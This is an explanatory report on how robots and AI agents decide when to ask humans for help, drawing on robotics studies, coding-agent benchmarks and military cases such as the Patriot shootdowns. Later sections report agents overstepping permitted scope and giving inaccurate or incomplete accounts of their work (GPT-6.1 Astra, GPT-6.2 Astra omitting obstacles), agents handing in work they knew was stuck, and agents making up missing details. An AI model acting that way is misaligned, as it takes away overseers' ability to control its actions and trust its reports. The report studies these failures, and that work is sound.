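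By late 2026, a robot could often detect that it was failing at a task much like those it had practised. Detection was much less dependable on new tasks. This evidence comes from robot arms handling household objects, not from battlefield vehicles. Seligmann and colleagues warn that robots in safety-critical settings, especially around people, cannot rely on their detector alone.

### Surprises that an enemy designs

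The tests in *SAFE* included no adversary. The main experiments by Seligmann and colleagues and by Rajaprakash and colleagues did not test deception either. They used disturbances that can occur by accident, such as clutter, a change of lighting or an unfamiliar object. An enemy would deliberately choose disturbances that fool the detector.

Suppose enemy soldiers hide a rocket launcher inside an ordinary bread van. The van looks like thousands in the training data, several models agree that it is a van, and it moves as the software predicts. Every signal of surprise therefore stays low until the launcher fires. The scout was already facing a machine surprise before then, but its cameras may have received nothing that would reveal it.

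An enemy can also exploit false alarms. If a convoy stops whenever its software detects something unfamiliar, a few oddly painted barrels beside the road could hold it up for an hour. Engineers could raise the alarm threshold so that the trucks ignore the barrels, but the trucks would then also ignore more real dangers.

A robot's average accuracy gives little protection against an enemy who can choose the situations it faces. A robot that picks the right option 85 percent of the time is still usually wrong in some kinds of scene, and an enemy who finds one can stage it repeatedly. The robot would then be right far less than 85 percent of the time, because that figure applies to cases drawn at random.

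Testers could measure this by building on SAIL-ON, which separated the people who invent surprises from the people who build agents. They could give a separate team a copy of the detector, let the team practise against it in private, and pay the team for dangers that the robot misses and for harmless objects that make the robot stop. The team should be free to change its tricks after every software update, as an enemy would.

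## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

After an alarm, true or false, the scout must decide whether to stop and ask the sergeant or carry on and accept the risk. If it asks, it needs a question that the sergeant can answer and an answer that it can use. Roboticists have worked on both problems since about 2000, mostly with small robots in laboratories and offices.

### Early robots that asked people for help

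*Collaborative Control* (Fong, 2001), a doctoral thesis, proposed that a remotely driven vehicle should ask its driver questions. Robots of the time typically took commands, and one that got into difficulty usually had no way to get advice, even when a little would have been enough. Under collaborative control, the robot can consult the driver much as it reads a sensor, for instance by sending a picture and asking whether there is room to drive through.

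In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) watched eight volunteers use the system for about an hour each, driving a small robot around a cluttered laboratory from a pocket computer. An indicator blinked when the robot had a question, and the volunteers had to stop driving to open the question and reply. The researchers provoked some of the questions with false temperature readings and a hidden emergency stop that stalled the motors.

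The robot's questions caused several problems. When the robot stopped because of the supposed heat and asked for a new safety limit, one volunteer set it very high "so I won't be bothered again". Another raised it slightly and expected a second question later. The robot also stopped and asked for a new limit whenever its battery voltage fell too low, and it kept repeating the question because the voltage dipped each time it turned on the spot. One volunteer compared these messages to spam and began to ignore the blinking light, assuming it was the same question again. Another got a run of questions while steering through a narrow passage, and stopped answering until the robot would not move. Some questions expired before anyone noticed them.

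The robot's questions helped novices understand what problem it was having. Experts liked the questions less, mainly because they tired of answering them. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource. Their study had no comparison group and did not measure performance, so it is useful for understanding how questions fail but provides little evidence on whether a robot that asks gets more done.

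Carnegie Mellon's CoBots applied the idea outside the laboratory. These wheeled office robots had no arms, so they asked people to press lift buttons or handle objects. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes the arrangement as symbiotic, with the robot running errands for people who make up for its limitations. *CoBots* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) reports that four of the robots drove more than 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings over three years. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso) argues that when nobody is standing by the lift, the robot should go to an occupied office and bring someone back, which makes finding a helper part of planning the route.

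The CoBots had an easier problem than the scout. Their designers knew the robots would need help at the lift, and almost any passer-by could give it. The scout may need help somewhere nobody predicted, from one of the few people with the authority to answer.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

A simple rule for both kinds of robot is to ask when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the expected loss from asking. The expected loss is each bad outcome's severity multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes.

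Suppose the cars on the bridge have shifted and left a gap that the scout might get through. In this invented example, a wrong decision loses 100 points because the robot could injure someone or get trapped in the crowd. Its software decides wrongly in 20 percent of such scenes, so acting alone has an expected loss of 20 points.

Asking carries four possible penalties. The question interrupts the sergeant (2 points) and delays the mission (3 points). There is a 30 percent chance that no answer comes, in which case the robot returns to its last checkpoint and the platoon loses its view of the village (30 points). If an answer comes, there is a 5 percent chance that the sergeant is wrong, which carries the same 100-point penalty.

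| | 30% chance of no answer | 50% chance of no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 | 3 |
| No answer, robot turns back | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Wrong answer | 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 3.5 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 |
| **Expected loss from asking** | **17.5** | **22.5** |
| **Expected loss from acting alone** | **20** | **20** |

The robot should ask in the first case and decide for itself in the second. Asking and deciding alone are equally good when the chance of no answer is 40 percent.

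The result depends heavily on what the robot does if no answer comes. Turning back loses 30 points and crossing alone loses only 20, so a robot free to choose would cross. The table is based on consent, which requires the robot to turn back. Under veto it would cross, and asking would lose 14.5 points in the first case and 17.5 in the second, making it worth asking in both.

If the robot needs consent only after it has asked, its calculation of whether to ask will favour not asking wherever the radio is poor. It would therefore ask least where its commander knows least about what it is doing. A commander who wants it to stay off the bridge without approval has to explicitly forbid it to cross without approval, whether or not the software's calculation favours asking.

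The penalty for interrupting a sergeant also varies. It might be 2 points if the sergeant is studying a map, but 12 if the sergeant is under fire. In the second case, the total penalty for asking would be 27.5 points, even with the better radio link.

Needless questions can also lead people to ignore later ones, as happened when Fong's volunteers stopped reading. With a 30 percent chance that the sergeant doesn't answer, asking saves 2.5 points. If a string of pointless messages raised that chance to 40 percent, the saving would disappear for every later question. A question is certainly pointless if the robot would do the same thing whatever the answer.

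The robot's estimate of its own error rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. In an unfamiliar scene, its software may estimate a 2 percent chance of error when the true chance is 20 percent. The robot would then calculate an expected loss of 2 points from acting alone and never ask. Conformal prediction can help in familiar conditions, but it doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do or how much each question would burden the operator.

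### A trial with a walking robot

Few designers could write down these losses for every situation. A robot could instead learn from records of when help was useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues tried this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), with a robot that explores unfamiliar ground while a person supervises it from a distance.

At each moment, the software either lets the robot continue or asks a person for help. It decides based on the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. It also learns to predict how much ground the robot would cover by itself and how much farther it would get with a person's help.

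The researchers trained the software on 134 simulated missions, with simulated helpers modelled on 27 real operators. The software earned a point whenever the robot explored new ground and lost one when it did not. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground the robot then explored. If help made no difference, the software lost a point. If no help came, the software gained a point when the robot stayed stuck, because the alert had been justified, and lost one when the robot freed itself.

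The baseline was a fixed rule of the kind many practical systems use. It raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The researchers tuned these limits on separate test missions, so the comparison was fair.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. When the robot needed help, they could place a waypoint on a map for it to walk to. Throughout each session, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

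| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14 percent more ground than with the fixed rule and sent 37 percent fewer alerts. Workload was significantly lower than in either of the other conditions. Trust and people's ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly. The robot also got going again about three seconds sooner after an alert, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

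The learned policy's saving seems to have come mostly from cutting useless alerts. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight useful and nine useless alerts per session under the fixed rule, compared with seven useful and four useless under the learned policy.

People reported the highest workload when the robot never alerted them. Without alerts they had to keep checking the map, and several said an alert was most welcome while they were busy with the pictures. So a robot that asks for help can save an operator's attention as well as take it up, provided the operator trusts the robot enough to stop checking the map when there is no alert.

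The flat trust scores are not a reason to prefer the fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues suspect that people found the rule slightly more trustworthy because it reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, that they would have noticed themselves. An alert that comes before the robot visibly stops may be more useful but seem arbitrary.

Alerts that look useful can also make a policy seem better than it is, because the robot might have freed itself without help. The researchers checked this in simulation by replaying 40 moments with and without a person's intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95 percent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). In simulation, the learned policy also beat a simpler rule that asked for help whenever the robot's predicted progress was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough. The outdoor trial did not include that rule, so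 real operators might have done just as well with it.

### How far the result carries over to combat

The trial resembles the scout's job in some ways, since the robot was unarmed, the ground was partly unknown, and the supervisor had other work to do. A learned policy would probably help a platoon as it helped these volunteers when the robot reaches a dead end or narrow passage, or keeps circling the same spot.

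The software learned to ask for help when the robot would otherwise make little progress, but its scoring does not distinguish safe ground from mined ground. If the scout forced its way through the crowd or drove along an open road towards an ambush, the policy would be unlikely to raise an alert, because the robot would still be exploring new ground quickly.

The software also lost only one point in training for a useless alert, the same as for a moment without progress. In the field, such an alert could give away the robot's position. Armed forces would need different scores, and to set them they would have to decide how many minutes of exploration are worth the loss of one robot or an injury to one bystander.

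Software that learns when to ask for help would need records of past problems, the help operators gave and the results. Exercises could supply thousands of these records for blocked tracks and wrong turns, but very few for ambushes, and those ambushes would be scripted. For rare and deadly events, a commander's explicit limits are likely to be a better guide than what software could learn from so few examples.

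Even the better policy sent about one alert a minute. That rate suited volunteers who supervised one robot for half an hour in all, but a sergeant with four such robots would get an alert about every 15 seconds.

### Putting the question

The trial tested when a robot should ask for help but not how it should word the request. A plain "Help needed" makes the person work out what is wrong, what the robot needs and which object is involved. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Stefanie Tellex and colleagues describe furniture-assembling robots that make more specific requests. A robot that could not reach a part would ask for the white table leg on the black table. The software estimated how a listener would interpret each possible request and favored one that clearly identified the right object and action. People helped more effectively when they received these requests than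 when they received general ones.

A robot may also need to ask for information. Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021) examined how people do this in *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?*, a study that involved the US Army Research Laboratory. They had 22 volunteers play a robot on a virtual spacecraft. Each volunteer had to find six tools with made-up names among 12 other objects and put them in the right places, some of which were locked. Volunteers could send text messages to a "Commander", played by a member of the research team, who revealed as little as possible.

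The volunteers asked 760 questions, an average of 34 each in about 35 minutes. Roughly three in four were open questions, such as what colour something was or how to unlock a crate. The rest asked for confirmation, such as "The green one?" People who know little about their surroundings evidently ask many questions, though the study used made-up names to prompt them.

Questions about where to find a tool were useless because the Commander did not know where the tools were. Among volunteers who received instructions from the Commander, those who used a larger share of their questions to ask about locations tended to do worse (r = −0.72). This correlation comes from only about ten people, and some of them may have asked about locations because they were already lost. Still, a robot should have some record of what its operator can see and know.

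Gervits and colleagues also warn against copying human questions too closely. A person can use the answer to "What does it look like?", but a robot may not be able to interpret it, so the robot should ask about features that its sensors can recognise.

The Army built these findings into a program that picks questions by itself. According to Tech Briefs in January 2023, the program represents what the robot knows as a network of probabilities and chooses the question that should yield the most information about something unfamiliar. Suppose a soldier asks for a tool the robot has never seen, and the bench holds eight candidates, two in each of four colours. One of the eight is striped. Asking for the colour leaves two candidates. Asking whether the tool is striped will usually get a "no" and leave seven. The colour question is better, unless the light is too poor for the robot to tell red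 from brown. The researchers had shown the program working only in a virtual environment, on the same kind of tool-sorting task.

Fong's volunteers ran into similar problems with wording. The robot's "Can I drive through?" came with a picture from its camera, but one volunteer could not tell what it meant to drive through. Fong and colleagues suggested marking the obstacle or the intended route on the picture. Another volunteer thought that answering took some knowledge of robotics. For the scout at the bridge, these findings suggest some changes:

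| Weak question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I drive through?" | The picture shows three gaps | "Can I take the gap marked in red? It is 1.6 metres wide and I need 1.5." |
| "What is happening on the bridge?" | The robot cannot use a free description | "Is this a checkpoint? Yes, no or can't tell." |
| "How deep is the ford?" | The sergeant does not know either | "Ford depth unknown. Try it, wait or come back?" |
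| "Raise the limit for obstacles?" | One answer could silence later warnings | "Cross this gap once?" |

The "can't tell" option matters because a sergeant who must choose yes or no may guess, and the robot would treat the guess as knowledge. The last row addresses the case of the volunteer who raised the temperature limit to stop the questions. She was dealing with one interruption, but her answer gave the robot permission to run hot from then on. A robot that needs a single decision should ask only for that, and permission for later cases should be a separate choice.

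The scout also needs a rule for repeating questions. It could avoid asking again about a gap the sergeant has already refused, unless the gap's width or the crowd has changed enough to make a different answer likely.

### How often software agents stop to ask

The largest body of evidence on machines that ask for help now comes from software. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and take many steps without further instructions. Like a robot, it often works from incomplete orders, and it can stop to ask its user a question.

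Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

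In a sample of the stops, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13 percent of cases and to get approval before acting in 11 percent.

The agent asks more when the work is harder. Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features of the product could affect the numbers. Claude itself also sorted the stops into categories, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

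Testers have to know what information is missing to judge whether an agent asks at the right moments. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent usually had to start work before it could notice a gap. It could then question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing facts.

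The results for the 150 database tasks were poor, even though agents had three attempts at each:

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

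No model solved more than 9.4 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The models probably filled the gaps with common engineering practice, which was wrong for the task.

The problem is smaller in everyday work than these figures suggest. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing, and an agent failed a task if it missed even one fact. Many gaps in real instructions are harmless or have an obvious default.

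The way the models failed is more worrying for robots. The GPT models mostly did not detect that anything was missing, but Claude often did. In 45 percent of one group of its failures, Claude recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and handed in the work anyway. A better detector of surprise would not fix Claude's failures of this kind, because it had already detected the problem but did not ask about it.

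Training can improve that step. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model with 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and a model trained only on databases also improved at programming. On those scores alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant. That threshold is sensible when a question takes up a few seconds of a programmer's time, but the deduction would have to be much larger for questions to a sergeant under fire.

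The models in this study date from early 2026. Agents have since improved at many things, but they do not seem to have improved as much at asking. In July, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that even advanced models asked few useful questions about ambiguous requirements. Reasoning models wrote better code when the requirements were complete, but they were not much better at asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. In other tests it cites, ten language models asked too little, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. A robot on a long mission could likewise ask too little and make up details such as a grid reference, which would look just like a real one.

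*CONTRA* (2026) reported that software agents left to decide for themselves what to ask often miss necessary questions. In its method, the agent first searches widely for possible questions, then keeps mainly those whose answers would change what it does. With a limit of five questions per task, this method found more of the necessary questions than the others tested. A robot could use the same two steps, though it would have less time for the search.

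### When the machine has no authority to decide

An agent can also fail to ask because it is confident, and do more than it was permitted to do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, partly for this reason. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a problem with "scope authorization", meaning whether the model keeps to what its user has permitted. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

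OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, confirmed the main points. She says in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on how it told users about its work, although it had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports her saying that it remains difficult to balance staying within permitted limits with pushing through obstacles. Armies face the same difficulty. They want a scout robot that keeps going when it meets a parked car, but training it to persist could also make it more likely to drive round a roadblock that it should have reported.

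The ask-or-act calculation cannot settle such cases, because it compares only the losses included in the robot's software. Suppose the scout has orders to stay on the near side of the river. The bridge is blocked, and the software estimates a 99 percent chance that the robot can use the ford safely. If a mistake again counts as a loss of 100, acting alone has an expected loss of 1, so the calculation favors crossing. But the order may exist because friendly artillery is about to shell the far bank, and nobody told the robot. A limit on the robot's authority therefore has to override the calculation. The robot can use the calculation to decide whether to ask about actions within its orders, but it must get permission before crossing the river, even when the estimated risk is low.

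The limit would be safer in a separate program that blocks the movement until approval arrives, because the model carrying out the task would then not control whether the movement is allowed.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's safety document for it and a companion model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If a scout robot did that, it might tell the sergeant that it had reached the village but not mention a roadblock on the way where it should have asked for help.

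## Whether a person can answer well and in time

Suppose the scout correctly halts at the bridge at 14:10, detects the crowd, and sends a marked picture with three options and a deadline of 14:20. Getting a useful answer now depends on whether the radio works, whether a sergeant with other things to do can reply in time, and whether the reply still fits the scene when it arrives.

### From the robot to the sergeant and back

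When the link works, the signal travels quickly. Even through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a question and its answer spend only about half a second travelling. Encryption and video compression add to the delay, which is a nuisance when steering a robot by joystick but hardly matters when choosing between a bridge and a ford.

Noticing the message takes longer. If the sergeant glances at the screen once a minute, a silent message waits 30 seconds on average. The sergeant then has to work out what is happening at the bridge. Self-driving cars offer a rough comparison. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control after a non-urgent request from the car. Those drivers could look at the road, while the sergeant has only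 one picture of a place he or she may never have seen.

So an answer could easily take a minute, even over a perfect link. People on foot cover about 80 metres in that time, and a gap that was clear in the picture may be full of traders by the time the approval arrives. The robot should compare the current scene with the picture it sent, and hold if the gap has changed.

### When the link fails

Drones had a limited part in ground combat when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By 2024, both sides were using them for many lethal and nonlethal tasks, according to the Modern War Institute. The institute describes autonomy as a way to make drones less vulnerable to jamming. In Ukraine, this autonomy is usually limited to the last stretch of flight. A pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone over that stretch, where jammers are often strongest and hills or buildings block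 the signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

Those figures are wartime estimates, not controlled trial results, but the size of the gain explains why armies want the software. The software also changes what the pilot's approval covers. The pilot approves the target while the picture is good and cannot withdraw that approval once the link is lost, so the drone will still hit the vehicle even if it turns out to be an ambulance.

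Some crews avoid jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre behind the drone. This keeps a person in control to the end, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Another approach is to send less data. A short message can get through interference that breaks up video, because the radio can repeat it or send it slowly. *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2010) compared remote driving with a robot that chose among six preset "plays", such as following the machine gunner or bringing up ammunition. The robot chose by reading sensors on the soldiers' bodies and weapons. Remote driving sent about 484,000 bytes a second over the network and the preset plays about 6,600, a 73-fold reduction. The scout could send its question as a line of text, but the sergeant would then have no picture to check it against.

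### How many robots one person can serve

A standard estimate, which goes back to the roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, is:

robots per person = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If each robot can work alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a sergeant can attend to five others while the first one works, and so can manage six robots in total.

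Each robot needs one minute in every six, so six robots would leave the sergeant no time for the map, the radio or a rifle. The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to remember what each robot was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added such delays to the interaction time. If the sergeant needs an extra minute to catch up with each robot, the sum becomes 5 ÷ 2 + 1, or 3.5, which in practice means three robots.

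The estimate fails when the robots all ask at once. Suppose smoke drifts across the valley and all six halt and ask for help at 14:10. Even if each answer takes only one minute, the sergeant answers the first robot at 14:11 and the last at 14:16. If each robot turns back after three and a half minutes without an answer, three will turn back before the sergeant can answer them. Jamming, nightfall or a faulty software update could also make all six ask at once. Software could merge their questions into one, such as "There is smoke in the valley. Should all robots hold or return?", but only if it recognised the common cause and one answer suited every robot.

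Field exercises in DARPA's OFFSET programme give a much higher number than the estimate. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied commanders who each directed a swarm of ground robots and small aircraft at Army urban training sites. Their team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), and ended up with a fleet of 183. IEEE Spectrum reported that the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in one especially demanding exercise.

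The commanders managed this because they chose what the swarm did next instead of attending to each vehicle. Most of the vehicles never needed an answer from them. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback.

The 3 percent is an average and was not spread evenly. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. ZME Science reports that the trigger was often the need to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, more than the number of robots. Robots are most likely to need help at those moments, so a long queue of requests could form while the commander is overloaded, even if the average is low.

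"One person" can also mean one person with a staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that divided its people into five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support crew.

Search, the test pilot, says he can fly one drone at a time if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. Someone other than a pilot could answer the drones' questions, and CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines whether the pilot or a command centre should direct such aircraft. A command centre has more people to answer, but its communications link is usually longer and gives an enemy more to attack.

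### Looking down at a screen

A soldier on foot also has to look away from the fight to give each answer. Dorneich and colleagues cite a US Marine Corps exercise, Urban Warrior, in which new computer displays increased casualties because the marines concentrated on their screens. A soldier who is surprised while driving a robot may not have the seconds it takes to put down the controller, pick up a weapon and work out what is going on.

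In one field test, a squad attacked a fixed position with a robot in support. The soldier responsible for the robot spent 70 percent of the mission operating it when it was under remote control, and 10 percent monitoring it when it chose its own plays. Letting the robot choose probably does save the soldier time, but the test had five participants, and only one of them controlled the robot. The two figures are also hard to compare, because the first comes from network logs of joystick commands and the second from the soldier raising a hand when he was monitoring the robot, which he may sometimes have forgotten to do.

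Better displays would help a little, but the soldier still has to look at them. Smaller screens are easier to carry, and *Robotic Displays for Dismounted Warfighters* (2011) found that soldiers could work adequately with a handheld video window as small as 4.3 inches. It also found that helmet displays that cover one eye could cause problems.

### After hours of watching

An operator with little to do can be as poor a helper as one with too much. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a reliable robot is much the same job.

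*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that air-defence operators who only monitor a system are slower to notice that something is wrong, and then slower to take over because they first have to rebuild their understanding of the situation. A US Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long runs of success also make operators check less, and over months they lose the skills they would need to step in.

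A robot that asks for help relieves the operator of some of this watching. But the operator has then not been following events, so the request has to include the necessary background. Regular practice might also help. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags so that screeners have something to find, and a robot could similarly send practice questions in quiet periods. Hawley warns, though, that the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are hard to simulate.

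### The Patriot shootdowns

The general asked because Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, had shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

Patriot needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. With so few real targets, even a low rate of false identifications was dangerous.

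The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

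This was closer to consent than to veto, since the crew launched the missile. But they had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked outside information that might have shown the aircraft was friendly. The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two kinds of query in use. A display reading "No reply; one of two codes not checked" would have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol.

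The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. This counts against the argument from speed, though waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. The American investigation found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

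In the second case, people had a veto. After the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything could fire. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that ready launchers in automatic mode would fire by themselves. One launcher fired, and its interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

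The director could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers that unfair. To abort it, the director had to realise that the order had started an attack and recognise that the track was false before the interceptor arrived. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the crew's formal powers.

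Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, but the British board independently criticised the training. US Patriot units did intercept ballistic missiles in nine of their 11 engagements, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

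In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

### Who follows bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive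 testing and training" or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include changes for better and for worse, so they show how readily each group follows advice without showing how readily it follows bad advice.

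A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample on the same task. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

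The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but the count looks wrong. Its total for the cadets is 516, close to the 524 or so easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Anyone who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

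Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser was well tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows that cadets pay attention to such statements, but not that they benefit from them. A robot that overstated its testing might mislead cadets more than civilians.

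Training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the study cannot prove it because the cadets had volunteered and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. The test lasted a median of 12 minutes, so it does not measure how well someone performs after ten hours on shift.

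### When nobody answers

A machine whose question goes unanswered can stop, return or continue within set limits. Each of these fallback actions carries different dangers on the ground and in the air:

| Fallback | Scout at the bridge | Uncrewed jet on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Easy to find again, but exposed | Can only circle, which uses fuel and makes it easy to track |
| Return | The platoon loses its view of the village | Approaches friendly air defences, perhaps without a working transponder |
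| Continue within limits | May take the ford under orders that have since changed | May meet aircraft that have entered its area since contact was lost |

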